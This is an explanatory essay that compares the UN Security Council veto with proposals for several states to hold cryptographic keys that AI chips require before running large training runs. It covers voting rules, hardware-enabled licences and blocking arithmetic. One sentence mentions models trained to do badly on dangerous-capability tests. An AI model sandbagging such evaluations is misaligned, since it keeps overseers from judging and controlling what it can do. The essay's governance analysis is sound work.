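# The UN Security Council Veto as a Precedent for State-Held AI Compute Keys

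## The Security Council veto and the idea of state-held compute keys

The Security Council is the United Nations organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, or P5) hold permanent seats, and any one of them can veto most Council decisions by voting no. The P5 cast 320 vetoes against 264 drafts and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the organisation Security Council Report. More recently, on 1 October 2026, the General Assembly met to discuss a Chinese and Russian veto of a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

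Some AI governance researchers have sketched a comparable power over AI. In one version, several states would each hold a secret cryptographic key, and the specialised chips that carry out the largest AI computations would not start one until the key holders had approved it. The veto is the closest long-running case of a few states each being able to block what the others want, so the permanent members' record may suggest how key holders would behave if every one of them had to consent. But a Council vote differs from a signature that a chip checks, and some of the differences lie in how the Council votes.

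### What the Council can do

Article 23 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lists the permanent members of the Security Council by name. It still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, although the People's Republic of China has held the Chinese seat since 1971 and Russia now holds the Soviet one. The General Assembly, where every UN member sits, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and a retiring member cannot be re-elected immediately.

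The veto matters because all UN members agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The General Assembly can debate the same wars and make recommendations about them, but it cannot bind states in this way.

Under Chapter VI of the Charter, the Council can investigate a dispute, call on the parties to settle it peacefully and recommend terms. Under Chapter VII, once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can authorise the use of force or order states to apply sanctions. It imposed mandatory sanctions on Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in 1966 and a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. These were the only sanctions regimes it authorised during the Cold War, according to Security Council Report. The veto applies under both chapters, although some states at the 1945 San Francisco conference,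 which drafted the Charter, fought to keep it out of peaceful settlement.

### Article 27, step by step

Each of the fifteen members has one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes in favour. Under Article 27(3), all other decisions need nine votes in favour "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", though a party to a dispute must abstain from certain votes on its peaceful settlement. The article does not use the word "veto", which is the usual name for the power of any of the five permanent members to block such a decision by voting no.

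A substantive draft therefore needs at least nine votes and no permanent member voting against it. A veto in the strict sense is a permanent member's negative vote that defeats a non-procedural draft with the nine votes it needs. If a draft has only eight supporters and a permanent member votes against it, the draft fails because it lacks a ninth vote, so the negative vote is not a veto in this sense.

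| How the fifteen members vote | Procedural matter | Any other matter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 permanent and 4 elected members for, 6 elected members against | Passes | Passes |
| 14 for, 1 permanent member against | Passes | Fails: veto |
| 8 for, 1 permanent member against, 6 abstaining | Fails: short of nine | Fails: short of nine, so no veto |
| 10 elected members for, 5 permanent members abstaining | Passes | Passes, by long practice |

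The nine-vote requirement also lets elected members block a resolution. Even when all five permanent members support it, they need four more votes, so seven elected members can stop it by withholding theirs. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a digest of the Council's practice from 1946 to 1954, reprints a joint statement on voting in which the governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference emphasized this power. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes, so the sponsors pointed out that five non-permanent members acting together could also exercise a "veto". This is correct but offers little reassurance, because elected members need several governments to block a resolution, while any permanent member can veto it alone.

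### The procedural exception and the double veto

Procedural matters include what goes on the agenda, who may speak, and when to suspend or adjourn a meeting. These decisions can matter a great deal to a government that wants to keep the Council from discussing something. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018) counts 18 procedural motions that the Council adopted between 1990 and 2017. At least one permanent member voted against 17 of them, so those 17 would have failed had the veto applied. In December 2017, for instance, China called for a vote to try to stop the Council from discussing human rights in North Korea. It lost, as opponents of that discussion had in each of the previous three years.

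Proposals under the exception still need nine votes. According to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote*, six of the twelve proposals that members put to a procedural vote between 2014 and February 2020 failed, and four passed with exactly nine votes. Combined with the earlier count, this means five of the seven votes after 2017 failed. Sponsors of some motions began getting nine or more governments to back a letter to the Council's president beforehand, to be sure of the result.

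In their 1945 statement, the sponsoring governments, later joined by France, answered the question of who decides whether a matter is procedural in their own favour. They expected few serious doubts, but said that any decision on this "preliminary question" would itself need the concurring votes of the permanent members. A permanent member could thus vote no twice, first to keep the Council from treating a draft as procedural and then to defeat the draft. This became known as the double veto, a term that Liang (1949), in *Notes on Legal Questions Concerning the United Nations*, already used with a sceptical "so-called" in front.

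Between 1946 and 1950 the Council voted five times on the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural, and three times a permanent member's vote against blocked the Council from treating it as procedural. One of the three votes, in May 1948, concerned a draft resolution to set up a sub-committee to hear evidence about Czechoslovakia. Eight members voted to call the draft procedural, two voted against and one abstained. Because one of the votes against came from a permanent member, the French president of the Council ruled that the draft was substantive. Four elected members challenged the ruling, but only six members voted to overturn it, one short of the seven then needed for a Council decision, so it stood. The draft itself then received nine votes to two but was vetoed.

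The manoeuvre failed in September 1950. Ecuador had proposed inviting the People's Republic of China to the Council's meetings on Taiwan. The Republic of China, which then held the Chinese seat, voted against treating the invitation as procedural, but nine members voted in favour and the British president declared the motion carried. When the Chinese representative objected and offered to take the ruling to the International Court of Justice, the president put the objection to a vote as a formal challenge. No member voted for or against the challenge, or abstained. Since nobody had voted to overrule him, the president concluded that his ruling stood.

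Nine years later the Soviet Union tried again, over a sub-committee to examine statements about Laos. It lost the preliminary vote by ten to one, and the Italian president ruled the draft procedural. A later volume of the digest, the United Nations' *Article 27* for 1959 to 1966, records both sides quoting the 1945 statement, as they had in 1948. One paragraph of that statement classed the creation of "bodies or agencies" as procedural. Another made investigations subject to the veto, on the ground that an inquiry might begin a chain of events ending in enforcement. A fact-finding sub-committee fits either description. The Council treated the Czechoslovak one as substantive and the Laotian one as procedural, though the statement's wording hadn't changed. The difference was mostly due to the president's ruling and other members' readiness to back him. Over time members came to accept a list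 of matters as procedural, including calls for an emergency session of the General Assembly, and arguments over the preliminary question became less common.

### How practice loosened the text

Read literally, "the concurring votes of the permanent members" seems to require all five to vote in favour, which would let any one of them block a draft resolution by abstaining or being absent.

The Council did not follow it. According to the United Nations digest, the Council adopted 64 apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 while one or more permanent members abstained, and all five permanent members affirmed that this was lawful. A few elected members had doubts. When the Council recommended Israel for UN membership in March 1949 with one permanent member abstaining, some of them argued that the Council had no right to amend the Charter through practice, but none formally challenged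 the president's ruling that the recommendation had passed.

Portugal raised a better objection in 1966, after the Council had grown from eleven members to fifteen and the required majority from seven to nine. The old Council had only six elected members, so no resolution could get seven votes without the support of at least one permanent member. In the new one, the ten elected members could pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained. Portugal thought that a doctrine that had been tolerable in the smaller Council urgently needed to be re-examined in the larger one, especially for Chapter VII decisions such as the resolution on Southern Rhodesia that had prompted its letter. Portugal's arithmetic was right, but the UN's lawyers did not accept its legal conclusion.

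The International Court of Justice addressed whether a permanent member's abstention blocks a resolution in its Namibia opinion, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). The Council had asked for an advisory opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument. It found that the Council's presidents and members had "consistently and uniformly" treated voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution, and that the UN's membership had generally accepted this practice. It also found that a permanent member wishing to block a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote".

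A permanent member that does not fully agree with a draft but does not wish to veto it can abstain, according to *Voting System*, a short public guide from the United Nations. China has often done so. Security Council Report found that over the decade to 2025, China abstained on drafts about Syria, Mali, Yemen and several other subjects on which Russia cast the only veto. One can only guess how many resolutions would have failed if each permanent member had been required to vote yes or no, but the 64 early decisions suggest a fair number.

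Absence came to have much the same effect as an abstention. In January 1950 the Soviet Union announced that it would stay away until the Council excluded the representative of the Republic of China, and its seat was empty from 17 January to 1 August. When war broke out in Korea in June, the Council adopted its resolutions on the conflict without the Soviet representative, who would presumably have vetoed them. The Soviet Union called the resolutions illegal. It argued that the man in the Chinese seat did not represent China, so two permanent members had been absent, and his vote, one of the seven for the resolution of 27 June, did not count. Other members answered that an absence was like an abstention and that only the Council could decide who represented a member, and the resolutions stood.

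### Compute, signatures and keys

"Compute" is short for computing power, meaning chips and the calculations they can perform. Developers train a modern AI system by running very large amounts of data through it while software adjusts the system's internal numbers until it does its tasks well. Each complete process is called a training run. A training run for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, can occupy thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. This makes computing power easier to locate and count than data or software, which anybody can copy.

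A cryptographic signature is a way of approving a digital file. The signer produces it through a calculation that combines the file with a secret key, in effect a very long number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A compute key is a secret key whose signature AI chips require before they run, or keep running, specified computations. A key panel is the group of states that hold the compute keys.

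Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described the underlying idea as dividing control of a metaphorical "start switch" for large computations. Chips would run a workload only after all the parties had signed it. For use within one country, they suggested regulators, independent auditors or an international body as the parties. A key panel would give that role to states. They compared the scheme to nuclear weapon locks that take more than one authorised person to open.

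Dividing the keys is meant to keep any one government or company from using frontier AI alone. A single regulator holding the switch could forbid dangerous training runs, but it could also license only its own. Dividing control among several holders makes it harder for one actor to take a step that affects everyone. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that every party with a veto over technical advances acquires enormous power, and that procedures giving many people a veto have a record of blocking desirable things as well as bad ones. They called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. As of October 2026, key panels are still proposals.

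A panel would face some of the Council's early difficulties, beginning with the preliminary question. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing outside such controls, so someone would have to decide whether a given computation is large enough, or of the right type, to need signatures. Any key holder that can veto that decision has a double veto, and the exemption for small users then depends on the holders' goodwill. Measuring computations is easier than defining an "investigation", which should help, but developers would have a strong incentive to split or relabel their work to stay below the threshold.

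Key holders would also need information that Council members usually don't need. Council delegates vote on a text they can all read, but a key holder would have to judge a training run whose details the developer may regard as a trade secret, and the developer may well be based in a rival state. Sastry and colleagues suggested that "zero-knowledge" proofs, which let someone prove a claim about a run without disclosing the data behind it, might eventually reduce this problem.

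The biggest difference is that the Council could decide, against the apparent sense of its own Charter, that a member who abstained or stayed away had not blocked anything, while a chip that requires every signature will not start the computation if one is missing. The chip cannot distinguish a holder who abstains from one who is still thinking or has walked out. Under that rule, the Soviet Union could have stopped the Council's action on Korea in 1950 simply by staying away. People who fear reckless training runs more than delayed ones may think this rule is right. Designers who don't could let a holder sign a statement of no objection, or require fewer signatures than there are keys, but they would have to build that in before the first dispute, whereas the Council worked out its answer over years of argument.

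## How keys held by several states would control AI chips

How a key panel would work has to be pieced together from published designs, and much of the detail comes from a small group of researchers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would add a tamper-resistant "guarantee processor" to AI chips to verify or enforce agreed rules. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes circuits that stop a chip from working unless it has recently received permission. Petrie left open who would give that permission, but mentioned countries in an international agreement as one option. Together the two designs cover most of what would happen between a developer's request and a working chip.

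### One request, from developer to chip

Suppose five states hold compute keys, all five must sign, and a developer wants to train a new model on 50,000 chips. In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block controls a minor but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data. When a block needs permission, it generates a nonce, a random number so long that it will almost certainly never repeat. The chip's owner collects the nonces and sends them to the five states to sign. Each signature covers one particular nonce, so the owner can't reuse an old permission.

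The key holders also need to know what they are approving, and the guarantee processor could give them this information without exposing the developer's trade secrets. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure, and can read the data and instructions that pass through. It can sign a narrow statement, for instance that a model's training took less than a given amount of computation, or that the developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. Before a run begins, the developer could also place a limit on the chips that it can't lift until a set date.

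When a run is spread over thousands of chips, adding up each chip's running total can count the same operations twice. To avoid this, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each guarantee processor attach to its outgoing data a chip-by-chip log of the operations that could have contributed to that data. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. Adding running totals would give 5,000, but merging the logs gives the correct 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such chips already exchange. To discourage developers from splitting a huge run into small ones, the processor could hold back unexplained data from outside for about three months, so a run cut into ten pieces would take more than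 two years.

All this evidence is about the computation, but key holders may care more about its purpose. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip can't detect whether a user searching for software weaknesses wants to repair them or exploit them. Safety tests have a related problem, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the researchers consider reliable defence against this an unsolved problem. The five states would therefore have fairly good information about the size of the run but much poorer information about what the model will be able to do.

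Each state then decides whether to sign a licence for the nonces. Officials could not do this by hand. Under Petrie's illustrative figures of a thousand blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day, there would be two billion licences a day, each needing five signatures. Officials would more likely decide once whether to approve the run, and a secure server in each capital would then sign automatically. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, similarly separates a slow decision from a fast check. The decision sets a computing budget and an expiry date, and the check runs on the chip, deducting from the budget without contacting anyone.

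The length of the licence determines how long a key holder's approval binds it. A Security Council member votes once on a draft resolution and cannot later withdraw the vote. A key holder whose server issues daily licences can withdraw its approval on any day of a months-long training run by switching the server off. If one licence covers the whole run, the approval is closer to a Council vote.

When the licences come back, each security block checks them against public keys that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. The chip stores no secret key for a thief to extract. Petrie and Aarne wrote a routine for checking signatures from several signers on updates to firmware, the basic software that runs a device. The routine goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any from a signer who is not on its list and any repeats from the same signer. It tests the rest against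 the signers' public keys and accepts the update once it has counted enough valid signatures, but it has no step for counting refusals.

A valid licence adds to a number that Petrie calls the usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on, and every operation reduces it by one. If it returns to zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip can no longer compute correctly, even if nobody sends an order to stop.

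### Separate keys or shares of one key

There are two standard ways to make a chip depend on several states. In one, a multisignature scheme, each state signs with its own secret key, and the chip holds the five public keys and counts the valid signatures. Sastry and colleagues had this method in mind for their start switch.

In a threshold scheme, the chip holds a single public key, and each state holds only a share of the matching secret key. For example, if the secret is the number 7, it can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Three states receive one point each on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find where it crosses the axis. One state alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. A scheme that requires three states uses a parabola instead of a line,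 and one that requires k states uses a curve of degree k−1. Real schemes use very large numbers and let the holders compute a signature jointly, so nobody ever puts the secret key together.

Multisignatures and threshold signatures can both implement a k-of-n rule, under which any k of n key holders can authorise a decision, but only a multisignature shows outsiders which states signed. Security Council votes are public, and a permanent member has to raise its hand to cast a veto. A panel that wanted the same openness would need multisignatures or a separate public record. Even then, refusals would be harder to prove than approvals. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature is enough to prove that a state signed, but proving that it did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that contains its key.

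Changing the member states also works differently under the two methods. If five public keys are fixed in the circuit, a sixth state could get its own key only on new chips. A threshold panel could issue new shares of the same key to a new set of states. This would require the old holders to destroy their old shares, which others could hardly verify.

China's seat on the Security Council passed from Taipei to Beijing in 1971 without an amendment to the UN Charter. But a chip would accept any signature made with the right key, whoever held it. If the seat had been a compute key, the government in Taipei could have kept signing until someone replaced the chips or their firmware.

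### Three published designs

Sastry and colleagues' start switch is the simplest and vaguest of the published ideas. They suggested allocating power over large computations through digital "votes" and "vetoes", or giving the switch to a single third party. It would cover training runs and the riskiest inference jobs (the use of a model after its training). They did not specify who would have a vote and who a veto, and their most concrete version requires every party to sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what is still missing: a way to manage the keys, a procedure for choosing the signatories, a rule for signatories who don't answer, and an estimate of the delay that approval would add.

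In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that the panel sign rules instead of individual training runs. The guarantee processors would apply the rules automatically, for example by blocking any training run above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. A new version of the rules would need the signature of every approver, meaning a key holder whose refusal alone blocks a decision. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be a few major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. Each version of the rules would expire after a set time unless the approvers acted.

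This has a clear advantage over the start switch, because a developer who follows the rules doesn't have to wait for anyone's signature. The rules would also generally be the same for everyone, which makes it harder for a government to use its key against one company or country. But someone must write the rules as a computer program, and Aarne and Petrie concede that it may be impossible for a program to tell, from technical information on the chip alone, whether an arbitrary computation is dangerous. To make up for this, they would rely partly on inspections and shared test results.

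Unanimity also has opposite effects on caution in the two designs. With the start switch, the most cautious (or most obstructive) key holder determines which runs go ahead. But when key holders must approve a common set of rules, the most risk-tolerant one determines how strict new rules can be, as Aarne and Petrie point out. A state that wants to slow AI down would therefore have more power on the first kind of panel.

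Aarne and Petrie also considered a k-of-n rule for changing the rules. They worried that a large enough majority could collude to write rules that throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, either out of political hostility or to make a leading developer share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on approver status. They acknowledge that some people would welcome the majority's power, since it could restrain a state that was becoming too dominant.

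The remaining design uses operating licences, which are time-limited permissions that a chip needs either for certain actions or to work at all. Petrie and colleagues wrote that the chip could require a licence from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. Aarne and Petrie thought the first option could be useful because, if any one of several major states can keep a device running, they can disable it only if they all refuse to license it. A government that dislikes a foreign company could not shut down the company's chips by itself.

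Licences could also help when a government says it has lost chips. Other states may suspect that the chips are in a secret data centre, and verifiably refusing to license them would restore some confidence. The any-one rule works badly here because a single state that wants the chips to run can license them. The rule therefore protects a chip owner from well-founded objections as well as from bullying.

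The same technology can produce the reverse arrangement. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, one of several ways to preserve the balance of power, in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. The veto would be meant to give lagging states some leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share technology, though Aarne and Petrie would not expect states to use it regularly. A narrower veto on new kinds of training run would do less collateral damage but would be harder to build.

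### Keys that start and keys that stop

The effect of a veto depends on whether a state holds a start key or a stop key. A computation needs a start key's signature before it can begin, so a state can keep the chips idle by withholding it. A stop key's signature is needed to shut down a computation or a chip, so withholding it keeps the chips running. People who mainly fear an uncontrollable AI system will want it to be easy to refuse a start, while those who mainly fear that a rival power will switch off their economy will want each state to be able to refuse a shutdown.

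Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only dependable off-switch for a chip is a permission that expires unless the key holders renew it. A shutdown order signed by the key holders doesn't work reliably, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the order. Designers can choose how many states must sign a renewal, which also determines how many must refuse in order to stop the chip.

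Under a k-of-n rule, a decision fails if at most k−1 holders sign, so blocking it takes at least n−k+1 refusals. Under a 4-of-5 rule, one refusal leaves four signatures, which are enough, but two refusals leave only three. The Council's procedural votes need nine of 15 members, so blocking one takes 15−9+1 = 7 refusals.

Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n−k votes to block new rules by itself, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass the rules. The correct number is n−k+1, because a state with n−k votes leaves the other states with k, which is enough to pass the rules. If new rules need 67 of 100 votes, for example, a state needs 34 votes for a veto, not 33. The error doesn't affect their argument, but it would matter to a government bargaining over votes.

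When a chip needs a renewed licence to keep running, the formula ties the number of states needed to renew it to the number that can stop the chip by refusing. If all five states must sign, any one of them can stop the chip, whereas if one signature is enough, all five must refuse. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three states to keep the chip running and three to stop it. No rule based on renewals can make it hard both to keep a chip running and to shut it down.

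A panel could use one rule for beginning a training run and another for continuing it. Petrie and Aarne already allow the number of required signatures to vary by decision. Requiring five signatures to begin and one to continue would protect developers who have spent large sums on an approved run. But if testers found halfway through that the model was dangerous, one state could keep the run going even if the other four wanted to stop it. Requiring all five signatures throughout would prevent this, but any key holder could then threaten to stop a half-finished run to win concessions on trade or territory.

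A government can stop the chips in a data centre on its own territory by cutting the power, even if the other key holders object. The any-one licence therefore mainly protects computing from foreign governments, and offers little protection to a company whose own government wants to stop its computing.

### The arithmetic of blocking

If five states can each sign or refuse a request, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The share that authorises the request roughly measures how easily a panel can act.

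| Rule | Refusals that block | Combinations that authorise, out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 1 | 3.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 6 | 18.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 16 | 50.0% |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 26 | 81.3% |
| 1-of-5 | 5 | 31 | 96.9% |

These shares would be probabilities only if each state were equally likely to approve or refuse a request, independently of the others. If each state instead independently approved 90% of requests, the panel would authorise 59% of them under a 5-of-5 rule, 92% under 4-of-5 and 99% under 3-of-5. Requiring four signatures instead of five therefore prevents most accidental blocking. It helps much less against deliberate blocking, because governments don't decide independently. Two allies that always refuse together can block a 4-of-5 panel, just as one state can block a 5-of-5 panel, but they would need a third state to block a 3-of-5 panel.

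The Council's fifteen members can split into yes and no votes in 32,768 ways, and only 848 of these (2.6%) pass a substantive draft. For a 5-of-5 panel, the figure is 3.1%. On this measure, nearly all of the Council's difficulty in acting comes from the permanent members' vetoes, and the need for four more votes adds little.

This count leaves out abstentions, which the Council allows. If each member can vote yes, vote no or abstain, there are 14,348,907 voting patterns, and 146,796 of them pass a draft. If a permanent member's abstention blocked a draft, as a literal reading of the Charter suggests, only 26,025 would. The Council's more lenient practice therefore allows more than five times as many passing patterns.

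Another measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, measures how a voting rule divides power among members. It assumes that members join the supporters of a draft one by one, in random order. The member whose arrival first enables the group to pass the draft is pivotal, and a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. On the Council, an elected member is pivotal only if it joins after all five permanent members and exactly three other elected ones. The chance of this is 84 in 45,045, or about 0.0019. Because the indices of all fifteen members add up to 1, each permanent member has an index of about 0.196, roughly 105 times that of an elected member.

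Each member of a panel with five equal keys has an index of 0.2, whatever the value of k. A permanent member of the Security Council has almost the same index, 0.196, but can block a draft alone, which a key holder under a 3-of-5 rule can't do. The index divides a fixed total of 1 among the members, so it measures their relative power but not whether the panel can decide anything. A comparison of panels therefore also needs the blocking number and the share of authorising combinations.

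Both measures help in judging Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that a bloc of smaller states could act as one collective approver. If there are five major approvers and ten smaller states, and the bloc's signature requires six of the ten, each smaller state has an index of 0.0084. That is more than four times the index of an elected Council member, and five of the smaller states can block a decision where the Council would need seven. But only 386 of the 32,768 possible combinations (1.2%) can authorise anything. The smaller states gain influence mainly because they can block more easily, which makes the panel even less able to act.

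### What the hardware can do now

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Controlling training runs by requiring signatures from several parties was rated "speculative", and Ansari found no prototype. Off-switches and hardware-enforced licences were rated one step higher, as plausible but still needing research and development. Mechanisms ready today include physical inspection, export controls and cloud companies' power to refuse customers. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and relied on published work, so companies or governments may have got further in private.

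Some of the necessary parts already exist. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, carries identity keys that the manufacturer fuses into it. The chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and it can prove facts about its own state to an outside computer. The manufacturer therefore already has limited control over these chips as a single key holder, because they run only firmware it has signed. The H100 can also count its own operations, but Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, and an owner determined to mislead could defeat them. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, and Ansari, relying on an April 2025 report, wrote that the H100's protected mode did not yet work across several chips at once, although Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would support this.

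Location checks are closer to everyday use. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In late November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify their chips' identity and location with its tool, which already covered more than 100,000 processors, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

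The circuits for a true off-switch would take up little space on a chip. Petrie estimates that one security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. Time is the larger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole process would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin in earnest. If they began at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2030 and 2034, well after the 2027 target in Petrie and Aarne's design goals.

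Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update could perhaps make existing chips require occasional authorisation. This weaker version might arrive sooner because it needs no new hardware, but it would rely on whatever protection the chips already have. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who support a global pause in AI development, propose computing caps and licences as parts of a "Compute Pause Button". They accept that not all the mechanisms involving new hardware are ready to deploy.

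Security is harder to predict than cost or time, because a chip's owner can work on it undisturbed, and some owners would be governments with their own chip industries. Ansari argues that designers should aim for a lock that shows when somebody has tried to break it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than promise an unbreakable one. This is a sensible standard for checking whether states keep an agreement. It is less satisfactory for a start key, because broken seals would reveal a forbidden training run to the other key holders but not prevent it.

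States would also have to trust the factories. A government that suspects the designers of building themselves a backdoor has little reason to believe that the chip really requires its signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor, and the device would work only when both processors agree. They also suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished chips. Testing one chip in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips. Such testing might deter a large secret programme but would often miss a small one.

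Meanwhile the United States is moving towards controls of its own. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December 2026 the last of the necessary congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, though Congress had yet to pass the bill. The act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them disable it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring advanced processors to check a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

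If the US government issued those licences, it would hold a working compute key alone, without a panel. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues outlined a similar sequence, in which export controls help to get the hardware built and international control comes later. Other governments would then be asking the US to share a power it already had.

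## Why great powers receive blocking votes

The drafters of the UN Charter had the League of Nations in mind when they decided who could block Security Council decisions. Any member of the League's Council could stop a decision by voting against it, and the result was gridlock, according to Security Council Report. That gridlock was a reason to let fewer states block decisions. The League also struggled because the United States never joined, so the drafters had reason to give the strongest states whatever would persuade them to join the UN.

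At the Yalta Conference in February 1945, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that only the permanent members of the new Security Council would have a veto. A small state on the Security Council would therefore lack the veto it would have had on the League of Nations Council.

### The bargain at San Francisco

Some smaller states at the San Francisco conference argued that the formula violated sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same standing in law. They also warned that naming the permanent members in the Charter could make it hard for the UN to adapt as power shifted between countries. The Charter still lists the same five names eighty years later, which supports their warning.

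In the joint statement that also produced the double veto, the sponsoring governments answered that, as the world then stood, nobody could expect the permanent members to accept a duty to act on a decision they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told the delegates more bluntly that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also report, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. The threat was believable because Connally's fellow senators would have to approve the treaty, and the smaller states gave way.

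American officials also had doubts about the veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes Ruth Russell's history on how they reached their position. They realised that a veto would encourage inaction just when the great powers disagreed most, and their experts spent a long time looking for a voting rule that could override at least one permanent member. Every version failed because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into an unknown future war without American consent, and it did not believe Congress would either.

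### What the veto buys

The Security Council has no army. If it authorises force against an aggressor, some governments have to supply the soldiers, ships and aircraft, and in 1945 only a few could supply enough. If the other members could outvote one of these powers, it might refuse to send its troops, leaving the Council with a decision it couldn't carry out, or it might leave the UN. If the decision was aimed at the great power itself, it might fight, and the vote would have led to another world war. A veto stops the decision before any of this happens. It also lets the permanent members restrain each other without fighting.

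This is a good argument for letting a great power keep its own troops at home, and for not sending other countries' troops against it. But a government that only wants to stay out of a war needs just a right not to take part, whereas a veto also stops countries that are willing to go. The veto can even block an inquiry into a quarrel between two small states, which requires no troops. The sponsors warned that an inquiry might end in enforcement, but that is true of almost anything the Council does.

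Whether the smaller states conceded too much by accepting the veto depends on what would have happened if they had refused. If the United States or the Soviet Union would have stayed out, the smaller states lost little by accepting, because they could not have had a UN without the veto. If both would have joined with a narrower veto, the smaller states conceded more than they needed to. Nobody tested this in 1945, but the United States came close to doing so a year later, when it asked the Soviet Union to give up the veto on one subject.

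### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control nuclear technology. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. That March it published a report by two groups under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who led the technical advisers. They recommended that an international authority own and operate all the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. According to Wu, the advisers saw this system as an alarm. They estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and the other countries could go to war with conventional weapons in the meantime.

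President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch thought an alarm was not enough and wanted guaranteed punishment. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this, apparently because they thought it was politically unworkable at the time, but Truman approved it.

On 14 June 1946, Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) to the Commission, proposing an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The treaty would also fix penalties for five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch noted that the Charter allowed such punishment only if all five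 permanent members agreed, and he asked for an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

Baruch argued mainly that there would be no time for a long debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. In 1945 the United States had insisted on the veto to control when its own forces went to war, but now it wanted the Council to be able to punish a permanent member over that member's objection. Wu attributes the change partly to fear of the bomb and partly to mistrust of the Soviet Union, which had already used its veto often. She also suggests that Baruch, whom the secretary of state had stopped from pursuing general disarmament, may have tried to make up for it with a strict atomic treaty.

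Delegates received the speech warmly, but in private many of them criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

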